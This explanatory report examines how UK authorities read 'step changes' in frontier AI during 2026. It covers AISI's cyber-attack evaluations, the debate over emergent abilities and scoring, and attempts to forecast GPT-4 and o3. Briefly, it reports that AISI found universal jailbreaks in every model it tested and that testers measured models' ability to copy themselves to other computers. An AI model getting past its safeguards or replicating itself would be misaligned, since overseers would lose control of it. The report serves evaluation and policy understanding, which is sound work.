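# Step changes in frontier AI models and how governments read them

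## What a step change is, who measures it and who reports it

In 2026 officials began to describe new artificial intelligence models as a "step change" in capability. These are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little help. In May the UK's financial conduct regulator (the FCA), central bank (the Bank of England) and finance ministry (the Treasury) applied the phrase to the most advanced models as a group. In July the Governor of the Bank, Andrew Bailey (2026), applied it to a single model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in a letter to a parliamentary committee. By December the phrase was in the title of a blog post from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's technical authority on cyber security, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands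 a response* (2026).

Neither the three authorities nor the Governor defined the phrase. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, an article by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests the models, refers to "the step-change from recent models" without defining it. The article is about the length of hacking task that models can manage. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public account of its testing, has a glossary with entries for "plasmid" and "sandbagging" but none for "step change". Officials seem to have picked the term up as ordinary English, which is a problem because it has more than one ordinary meaning.

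### Three senses of the phrase

The term "step change" has at least three meanings. A large gain means a new model scores far above the previous best on the same test. A trend break means it scores above what the established rate of progress predicted for its date. A threshold crossing means it does something no earlier model could do. A striking new model often fits all three, so people treat them as one, but none of them implies another.

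Suppose a test has 100 tasks, including ten so hard that no model has ever solved one, and the best score has been rising by two points a month. Model A holds the record with 20 points. Three more models then come out.

| Model | Month | Score the trend predicts | Actual score | Gain on previous best | Hardest tasks solved | Sense of "step change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 20 | – | 0 | starting point |
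| B | 12 | 44 | 44 | 24 | 0 | large gain only |
| C | 13 | 46 | 50 | 6 | 0 | trend break only |
| D | 16 | 52 | 52 | 2 | 1 | threshold crossing only |

Model B more than doubles the record, but only because nobody had released a model for a year. Model C adds only six points, but the trend predicted just two for that month. Model D matches the trend exactly and barely beats C, but it solves a task of a kind no earlier model had solved.

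Which row matters most depends on the reader. A bank that built its defences with model A in mind has a problem when B appears, whatever the earlier trend. C matters more to someone planning for a capability expected in 2030, because a faster pace would bring that date forward, though one model is not enough evidence that the pace has changed. D matters to anyone whose security depended on the task being impossible.

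Threshold crossings can also mislead, because the claim that no earlier model could do a task often means only that none did it in the attempts it was given. AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at each task. A model that succeeds once in twenty tries will fail all ten about 60% of the time, and the tester will then record a zero. If the next model succeeds one time in five, it will probably score at least once, and the ability will seem to have appeared suddenly.

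AISI uses "step-change" to mean a trend break, referring to two models that beat its estimates of the rate of progress. Bailey's remark about GPT-5.5 is harder to classify. AISI described that model as "one of the strongest models we have tested" and the second to finish one of its simulated attacks. Bailey credited Anthropic's Mythos model with reaching that level first, so he is very unlikely to have meant a threshold crossing. He most likely meant a large gain over the previous year's models.

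### How testers measure a model

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The official British definition goes back to *Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit. It covers general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and, as quoted in Technology's Legal Edge's *Captain’s Log, Stardate 2023* (2023), "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". Because the definition refers to "today's" models, the set it covers changes over time. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) uses nearly the same description three years later for a quite different set of models. Anyone who calls frontier AI as a whole a step change therefore needs to say which models they mean and what they are comparing them with.

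Most of the official warnings of 2026 concern hacking, and the simplest test of hacking is the capture-the-flag task. The tester hides a short string of text, the flag, in a system that has a weakness. The model must find the weakness, exploit it and return the string. AISI sorts its tasks by the experience a human would need: technical non-expert, apprentice (one to three years of professional work), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (at least ten). These boundaries are rough, and in the summary of the same report AISI defines apprentice level as less than one year.

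Even an expert-level capture-the-flag challenge tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion chains together dozens of steps across several machines. To test whether a model can do this, testers build a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model must work its way through. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by AISI, describes a 32-step range called "The Last Ones", which runs from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Testers can report how often a model finishes or how many steps it completes on average. The choice matters because a model that always got stuck at the last step would score zero on the first measure and 31 out of 32 on the second. The range is also easier than a real intrusion because it has no defenders and the model isn't penalized for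 setting off an alarm.

A time horizon expresses a model's test results as a length of time. AISI's staff first estimate how long a human expert would take on each task in a set of self-contained hacking problems. They timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. They then use a model's success rates on shorter and longer tasks to calculate the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, AISI put this at 16 minutes of expert work, however long the model itself took. The figure applies only to tasks like those in the set. AISI's *Trends Report* plotted horizons at 50% success, which are longer than horizons at 80% for the same model, so the two kinds of figure do not belong on one chart. AISI can use the horizons of a series of models to estimate a doubling time, the number of months in which the best horizon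 doubles.

All of these scores depend on how much text the model may read and write in one attempt. Testers measure this text in tokens, each roughly a short word, and call the limit the token budget. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens per task for its time horizons and up to 100 million on its ranges. It keeps the smaller budget so that it can compare new models with older ones, and because without a cap the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. The published horizons therefore understate what a model could do for a user willing to pay for more tokens. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and standing instructions. After two weeks of work on one scaffold, AISI reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that its ordinary scaffold needed.

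Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Testers who want to know what a model is able to do often have them switched off. AISI did so on its hardest range, and warned in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. Testing without safeguards seems right for an agency concerned with determined attackers, because AISI has found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's refusals across a range of malicious requests, in every system it has tested. The effort this takes varies a great deal. For two models released six months apart, an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the older one and over seven hours for the newer. A score with safeguards off is therefore closer to what a skilled and patient attacker could do with the model than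 to what an ordinary customer could.

A single model name can also cover several versions, known as checkpoints, which companies save as they continue training a model. AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one finished "The Last Ones" in three attempts out of ten and could not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower". The later one finished "The Last Ones" in six attempts out of ten and "Cooling Tower" in three out of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could easily be luck, so the case for a real improvement rests on results improving on both ranges. AISI treated the improvement as real and concluded that a later version of the same model can change its estimate of the frontier. An official who cites "the Mythos result" therefore has to specify the checkpoint, the budget and the safeguards.

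### From the company to the public

An evaluator's findings depend on its access to the model. The company has the model's inner workings, its training history and all of its checkpoints. AISI sends the model text and receives answers through a connection, in some cases before public release and with different safeguards from the public version. It often cannot retrain the model to bring out further abilities, which is one reason it thinks it may underestimate how much the model can do. Access can also be a diplomatic matter. In a UK Parliament hearing, a committee chair put it to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models.

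AISI knows far more than it publishes. It withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks so that nobody can use them as instructions. It shares its results with the companies, which use them to strengthen safeguards, and with national security partners. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the NCSC and the defence science agencies work closely with the institute. AISI has also run briefings and exercises across government to prepare departments for capabilities that do not exist yet.

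The NCSC knows who is attacking whom, which a testing laboratory does not. Its assessment team combines classified intelligence with industry, academic and open sources, according to *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026). AISI also consulted the NCSC when building its newer test ranges. The NCSC's main product for the public is advice, which outsiders can check against AISI's published scores but not against the classified intelligence.

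In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the government body that tests AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, makes its own assessments, which the British government can endorse without a British test to support them. In December 2026 the prime minister's office said that Britain agreed with the NSA that recent breakthroughs by AI companies may present a serious risk to encryption, though neither an imminent nor a pervasive one, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). On hacking, by contrast, the British government could cite scores from its own institute.

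Ministers and regulators report next, and they leave out most of the numbers, partly because they act quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and by 16 April ministers had sent business leaders an open letter on AI cyber threats. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) carries the announcement, which relies on AISI's analysis of the model. The financial authorities' joint statement of May contains no test figures, while Bailey cited AISI's evaluation in a footnote. Regulators add knowledge of how well individual firms are prepared, which no tester has. Bailey told the committee that he could not disclose that information firm by firm and gave only an overall assessment.

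Small errors also occur at this stage. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the *Trends Report*, described an expert-level hacking task as one "requiring up to 10 years of experience", whereas AISI defines it as requiring at least ten. The release also presented the fortyfold rise in the effort needed to break a model's safeguards as progress "between model generations". AISI had compared two particular systems on biological misuse, one of the best-defended subjects, and had stressed how uneven progress was elsewhere. The release did state plainly that the findings were neither a forecast nor an assessment of real-world risk.

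Outside government, the wording moves further from the original. AISI wrote that Mythos Preview was "a step up over previous frontier models". The trade publication Computing put "unprecedented" in quotation marks in its headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, but AISI had not used the word in its article on the evaluation. In *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, a lawyer's summary of the joint statement (Hopkins, 2026) refers to "a step-change in threat actor capability". The authorities had written about the capability of models and what could follow from malicious use. A test of a model on a simulated network does not show whether criminals and hostile states have become more capable.

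### The baseline of December 2025

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, including more than 30 in its first two years. For most of that time, it shared the results mainly within government and with the companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full report came out on 18 December 2025, less than four months before Mythos Preview, so it is the natural baseline for what officials said in 2026.

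On hacking, AISI reported that the best models of late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks and that those of 2025 averaged 50%. In 2025 it also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task, which it later dated to April of that year. On software tasks that would take a human at least an hour, the best models succeeded less than 5% of the time in late 2023 and over 40% of the time by mid-2025. In 2024, models surpassed people with biology doctorates on open-ended questions. On simplified tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, the best success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025.

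The first expert-level task is a clear threshold crossing, subject to the caution about a handful of attempts. The software figures show a large gain, but it was spread across many models over a year and a half, and no single release stands out as the step. AISI left out the names of models and companies and wrote that it meant to show broad trends rather than compare developers. It also warned that the figures might mislead in either direction. They may understate what models can do with more computing power or better scaffolds, and success in a controlled test may not carry over to the real world, where cost, delay and the difficulty of fitting a model into existing systems get in the way.

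AISI charts progress as a line that stays flat until a model beats the record, then jumps to the new score. Every new record therefore looks like a step, whether the gain is model D's two points or model B's twenty-four. To tell whether a jump is unusual, readers have to check its size, the dates and the error bars.

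## Sudden abilities in early language models, and whether the scoring made them

Before the official warnings, some researchers already suspected that sudden jumps in ability came from how the models were scored, not from the models themselves. Researchers argued about this in 2022 and 2023, over language models that now look very weak, and the same objection applies to almost every later claim of a sudden ability.

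The dispute over sudden abilities was about model size, which is measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Companies often train a family of models that differ mainly in size. As the models in a family grow, their loss falls steadily, meaning that they give a higher probability to the word that actually comes next. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reported smooth improvement even in the loss on answers to arithmetic questions, but it also described "phases of learning". When the researchers asked for the first and second presidents of the United States, tiny models put no significant probability on the right answers. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both, and only still larger ones got both right.

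### Abilities that smaller models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In the paper's charts, scores stay close to guessing until the models reach some critical size, then rise well above it. Extending the flat part of the line would have predicted no rise. The definition therefore combines a threshold crossing with a trend break, with model size on the axis where AISI uses the date.

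Arithmetic was one of the clearest cases. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, researchers tested models of different sizes on 2,000 problems of each type and gave credit only for exactly correct answers. The full model, with 175 billion parameters, got 80% of three-digit additions right, while the next largest, with 13 billion, got under 10%. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers found only 17 of the 2,000 additions in the training data. In 2022, Wei and colleagues placed the start of the rise in accuracy on a mixed set of arithmetic problems at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and 68 billion for LaMDA, a family of Google models, so the critical size depended on more than the task.

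General knowledge scores showed a similar jump. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a test of four-option questions in 57 subjects, on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 43.9%. The researchers had no GPT-3 model between the last two sizes, so the rise may have been gradual over that thirteenfold range.

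*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, puts the number of such abilities at 137. Wei and colleagues raised the possibility that a dangerous ability might appear in the same way. They also looked at the loss, alongside the usual scores, on six tasks on which abilities had appeared suddenly. The six came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by many researchers. On all six, the loss improved at model sizes where the usual scores had not moved, so the small models were getting better at something that the scores did not show.

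### How a score can produce a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued more generally, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that many of the published jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, gives an analogy in *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023). An athlete's jump height rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply as that height nears one metre. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point with a formula in which an underlying score, z = a log s + b, rises gradually with a model's size s. If a test records a pass only when z is above some pass mark, the recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single size.

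On a multiple-choice test, a small change in a model's probabilities can cause a large change in its score. Suppose a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 45% to 55%. The usual score goes from 0 to 1 because the model now gives the right option the higher probability. The Brier score, which squares the difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20 (lower is better).

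All-or-nothing scoring of long answers can also make steady improvement look sudden. Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a model's loss per token falls smoothly with size, as a power law. The probability p of getting one token right then rises smoothly too. But if an answer has L tokens and earns credit only when all of them are right, the expected score is roughly p^L, which stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time will get a five-digit answer right about once in 400 tries, so it will usually score zero on a test of 100 questions.

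"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the scoring produced the sudden jumps. It used four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Scoring the answers as right or wrong made performance on the longer answers rise suddenly as the models got larger. Scoring the same answers by how many tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct them made the improvement smooth. With more test questions, every model scored above chance even under right-or-wrong scoring. The paper tested only four sizes, with a large gap below the biggest, so "smooth" here means that a few points lie near a gentle curve. Still, the small models clearly had some of the ability that their scores of zero had seemed to rule out.

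"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" found that at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of sudden improvement. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under two metrics, multiple-choice grading and exact match. These counts would prove little if testers simply used those two metrics most often. The paper also includes some re-scoring, which is better evidence. On tasks where LaMDA had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jump disappeared under the Brier score.

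The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where, as far as they knew, nobody had seen any. They trained small networks to compress pictures and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild pictures seemed to appear suddenly. In a second experiment, networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single images, but suddenly when they had to classify several in a row correctly.

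The image experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in the language models. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some of the reported abilities looked like products of the analysis, and said they had not shown that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Thirty-two steps in a row

The effect is strongest on long tasks. If a model must complete all 32 steps of a task, as in AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones", and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p³². The table also gives the average number of steps before the first failure, and the chance of at least one complete run in ten attempts.

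| Success per step | All 32 steps | Average steps completed | At least one full success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4.0 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 8.7 | 30% |
| 95% | 19% | 15.3 | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | 23.3 | over 99% |

The completion rate rises about fifteenfold between the 90% row and the 98% row, while the average number of steps less than triples. A tester who reports only completions will probably record none for the first model and about five out of ten for the second. The second model is doing the same things with a fifth of the errors, but these results make it look as if it has gained a new ability.

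Independence is a convenient assumption, and Schaeffer and colleagues state in a footnote that it "is not true" of tokens. It is not true of the steps of an attack either, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. It can be too high because steps differ in difficulty. A model that always completes 31 of the 32 steps but completes the other only one time in twenty averages 97% per step. The formula then gives a 38% chance of finishing, but the model finishes only 5% of the time. The estimate can be too low because failures cluster. Suppose a model succeeds at 99.9% of steps in half of its attempts, because it has understood the layout of the network, and at 80% in the other half, because it has not. It averages about 90% per step, for which the formula gives 3%, but it finishes nearly half the time.

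The formula also leaves out retries, which may matter most in practice. If a model can try every step twice, and the second try is as likely to succeed as the first, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99% and the completion rate rises from 3% to 72%. A larger token budget allows such retries, so a tester who raises the budget can produce an apparent jump in ability without any change in the model.

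### What survives a smoother score

Jason Wei answered the objection in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, partly by arguing that some jumps remain under other metrics. The 2022 paper had already re-scored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the scores still rose sharply at the same model size. Schaeffer and colleagues reasonably responded that some partial-credit metrics are themselves abrupt. One of them, BLEU, compares runs of up to four words and can give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because the answer contains no run of four.

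A task in which models transcribe text from the phonetic alphabet is harder to explain as an effect of scoring. The loss itself has a large kink on this task, which an all-or-nothing score cannot have caused.

Wei also argued that exact match is often the score people want. The answer to 15 + 23 is 38, and it isn't obvious how much credit 37 should earn. Counting wrong digits doesn't settle this, because 37 and 98 each have one wrong digit. Barak makes a related point about reasoning, where one wrong step can make the later steps wrong too. A model then has to get each step right to complete a long task, and researchers may not know how to break the task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has done it.

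This seems right for many safety questions. Someone who completes 31 of 32 steps towards control of a company's network does not control it, though they may have stolen something on the way. If the harm comes only with the last step, defenders need to know the completion rate, and a steep rise in it is a steep rise in danger regardless of how the smoother scores changed. But the smoother scores could have given warning of that rise. Officials should probably use the completion rate to judge how dangerous a model is, and the smoother scores to predict what next year's model will do.

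### Real jumps and lucky ones

Researchers usually train only one model at each size, because training is expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained very small models using hundreds of random seeds. The seed determines a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data, so any differences between models that vary only in seed should be due to chance. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the test used 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some models succeeding and the rest failing. No model below a certain size succeeded, and above that size the share of successes grew gradually.

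A single series of models can show a jump by chance. If 30% of training runs succeed at one size and 70% at the next, a company that trains one model at each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success. After seeing that, it would naturally conclude that the ability arrives at the larger size. With other random seeds, it could have seen two successes, two failures, or a success followed by a failure.

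The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure based on the loss, so exact-match scoring did not cause them. The researchers also looked for clusters in a real language model, Qwen2.5. They reset part of its smallest version 80 times and retrained each copy on a mixture of news text and a few MMLU questions. Some copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. With a version three times as large, every copy scored at around chance or better. This is weaker evidence than the addition experiment, because retraining part of a model is only a substitute for training it from scratch, and much of the difference in scores came from the format of the answers.

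*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looks for the cause of sudden abilities inside the network. The researchers tested Pythia, a public family of small models with copies saved throughout training, on simple tasks such as repeating a pattern from earlier in the text. The probability of the right token stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. The jump coincided with a change in the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it uses. Transplanting 16 of the new patterns into the copy from just before the jump recovered most of the performance. The jump came earlier on average, and more reliably, in larger models.

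Scoring is unlikely to explain this result, because a probability is already a continuous measure and the transplant points to a physical cause. However, the result covers only narrow skills in models with at most 410 million parameters, and the leaps happened during the training of a single model, not between models of different sizes. Models can learn narrow skills suddenly and still improve smoothly overall. A broad test may draw on thousands of such skills, which models learn at different times, so the average score rises gradually. But on a task that needs ten particular skills together, scores will stay near zero until the model learns the last one.

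Some researchers still think that smooth progress explains all of the apparent jumps. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) derives the S-shaped curves, which bend more sharply for longer answers, from steady improvement on single tokens, and treats emergence as a predictable effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published in November, holds that the choice of metric explains only some of the reported jumps, and that researchers cannot yet tell which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

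The middle position fits the evidence best. Scoring probably accounts for much of the original list. The best-documented real jumps are in models small enough for researchers to train repeatedly and examine internally. Nobody knows how often a frontier model gains an ability through a lucky training run, because finding out with Zhao and colleagues' method would require training the model many times.

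### Predicting a jump in advance

Even a jump that comes entirely from scoring will surprise people who cannot predict it. In 2023 Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures on small models could predict exact-match scores on large ones. Researchers have since found several partial methods, which *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reviews. One method measures tiny success rates directly by letting a small model try the same problem until it passes. Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task, which makes the jump appear at a smaller model size, and used the shift to estimate where the jump would appear without that training. Others found that abilities follow the loss more closely than model size, and often appear once the loss falls below a certain level.

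The first method takes far more compute for cyberattacks than for sums. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time would need about 1,260 attempts on average to complete a 32-step attack once, and each attempt on a cyber range can use a very large number of tokens. Counting partial progress is much more practical for such tasks, provided that the steps are of roughly similar difficulty.

Forecasts also work better when researchers control the conditions of training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that accuracy often follows a simple curve under those conditions. Among the varied models that companies release, it frequently departs from the curve because of sudden abilities, noisy scores and differences in training. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task scores from scale as "a challenge".

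Better checks are available for a jump that has already happened. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests testing whether the jump still appears when the metric, the subset of questions or the wording of the prompt changes, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it. An outside tester can do the first three checks with access only to the model's answers. Finding a mechanism requires access to the model's inner workings, which AISI often does not have.

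### Larger models and newer models

Nearly all of this research compares models of different sizes within a family, whereas officials who call a model a step change are comparing it with the models released before it. The two comparisons can give different results because a new release may differ from the last one in its data, training method and time spent reasoning, as well as its size.

By 2022, MMLU results had already shown that a smaller model could outscore a larger one. Google DeepMind's Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, and used a similar amount of computing power in training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 67.6%, 7.6 points higher than Gopher. It also beat the 63.4% that expert forecasters had expected for June 2023, more than a year early, which made it a trend break when measured by date.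 In the original MMLU tests, a model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on question-answering had likewise scored 48.9%, five points more than the largest GPT-3.

The size at which an ability appears also varies between models, so the size at which it first appears is not a safe lower limit for later models. Wei and colleagues listed 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which a Google model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, although GPT-3 with 175 billion had not. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), models with seven to nine billion parameters got at least 98% of simple additions right, whereas the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 had got only about half of even the two-digit ones right.

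A score can also jump without a new model. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 14.2% on multiplication with minimal reasoning and 97.8% with maximal reasoning. An answer counted only if its first 15 significant digits were right. If two companies had released those settings as separate products a month apart, the second would have looked like a very large step.

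The research on size therefore cannot show whether a particular release in 2026 was a surprise, which requires a trend over time. The objection about scoring also applies to such releases, because it concerns how testers turn a model's behaviour into a number, not why the behaviour changed. When a new model finishes an attack that its predecessor never finished, the first thing to check is how far the predecessor usually got.

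## GPT-4 and o3: attempts to see a jump coming, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI tried to predict GPT-4's performance before it finished training the model, which it released in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the predictions were accurate for the loss and for most of a coding test, but the report gives no advance prediction for the exams that made GPT-4 famous.

### What OpenAI could predict

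OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from a series of small models trained by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. It fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to their results, where C is the computing power used in training and b is negative, so the loss L falls as C grows. The loss that no amount of computing power would remove is c. OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4 shortly after the training run began, without using any results from that run, and the prediction was highly accurate.

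It is hard to tell from a model's loss what it can do, so OpenAI also predicted results on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems. It averaged the logarithm of the pass rate over many problems and found that this average roughly follows a power law too. It fitted the curve using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and recorded its predictions before training ended. The published chart covers only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

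OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems because the method needs a pass rate for each small model, and OpenAI can't estimate one for a model that almost never passes. The method can predict a rise in success from one attempt in a thousand to two in three, but not success on a problem that the small models never solve. It therefore can't predict most threshold crossings, the jumps that officials would most like to know about in advance.

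A forecast from smaller models would have wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would do worse on one task, Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, when luck made the outcome suggest the opposite. The task came from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. OpenAI's earlier models got worse at it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

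*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) gives a more general explanation for why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. They depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. A model that gives the right option a probability of 30% answers correctly if it spreads the rest evenly over three wrong options, but incorrectly if one wrong option gets 40%. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probability of every option. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, almost 16 points above the best earlier language model and 23 points above what expert forecasters had expected for June 2023.

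OpenAI said it would register predictions for more abilities before later training runs, and that it hoped other companies would too. Its o3 release announcement, two years later, contains no such predictions.

### The bar exam result

GPT-4's most widely publicized result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing test for American lawyers. OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile of test takers. GPT-3.5, the previous model, had scored 213, around the 10th percentile. This gain of 80 percentile points was far larger than those on similar exams. GPT-4 gained 48 percentile points on the LSAT, the law school admission test, and none on the writing section of the GRE, a test for graduate school applicants.

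In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) tried to trace the source of OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure. The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. The figure matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois, which is a poor comparison because most February candidates have already failed the July exam. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois were repeating the exam. The median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

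| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (matches OpenAI's figure) | about 90th | – | – |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| All first-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

(The last row comes from the paper's own table. Its abstract puts the whole-exam figure at about the 48th percentile.)

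GPT-4's score and its 85-point gain over GPT-3.5 are the same in every row, but its ranking against people falls. A model at the 68th percentile cannot have gained more than 68 percentile points, and GPT-4 was slightly below average among people who had qualified as lawyers. Martínez also reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the grading of the essays, which make up half of the exam. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who ran the original test reject the lower estimate. Using February candidates as the comparison group still seems hard to defend, and anyone who took "top 10%" to mean the top 10% of lawyers was badly misled.

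### Why governments chose to count computing power

In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, the British government announced a taskforce on such models. In November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The government launched the institute at its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They wrote that the risks of frontier AI arise partly because its capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". GPT-4 is a partial counterexample, since OpenAI predicted its loss very well without understanding how it worked internally. Predicting particular abilities from the loss is harder, including abilities in cyber security and biotechnology,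 the two fields that especially worried the signatories. They agreed to build a shared understanding of the risks and develop safety tests, but set no limits on models.

The United States and the EU set thresholds for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

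Compute is an attractive measure mainly because a company knows it in advance. The company has to plan a large training run and secure the chips for it, so it can tell a government that a model will cross the threshold before there is a model to test. Compute is also fairly easy to estimate. The European Commission (2025) describes one method based on the hardware and another on the model's architecture. For models like GPT-4, a common approximation is six operations per parameter for every token of training text. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, below the EU threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 3.6 × 10^25, well above it.

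The choice of a compute threshold also had scientific support. The power law that OpenAI used for GPT-4 links compute directly to loss, and models with a lower loss tend to be more capable. A high threshold also spares small companies, because few firms can afford such large training runs.

Still, compute was never a precise guide to ability, as Chinchilla's lead over Gopher had shown. Outsiders also depend on companies to disclose how much they use, and OpenAI kept GPT-4's training compute secret, citing competition and safety.

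### The result that arrived after the deadline

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a scientific review of the evidence, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). Its 96 experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before it answers. The report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, added a note about o3 before publication in January.

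The table compares the December results with those of o1, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, and those of the version of o3 released to the public in April 2025. Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded most of the December scores as OpenAI presented them. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the FrontierMath score, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI o3 Model Is a Message From the Future* reported the SWE-bench Verified score.

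| Test | o1 | o3 as announced | o3 as released |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) | up to 32% | 75.7% and 87.5% | 41% and 53% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | about 2% (best earlier model) | 25.2% | about 10% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 48.9% | 71.7% | 69.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 78.0% | 87.7% | 83.3% |

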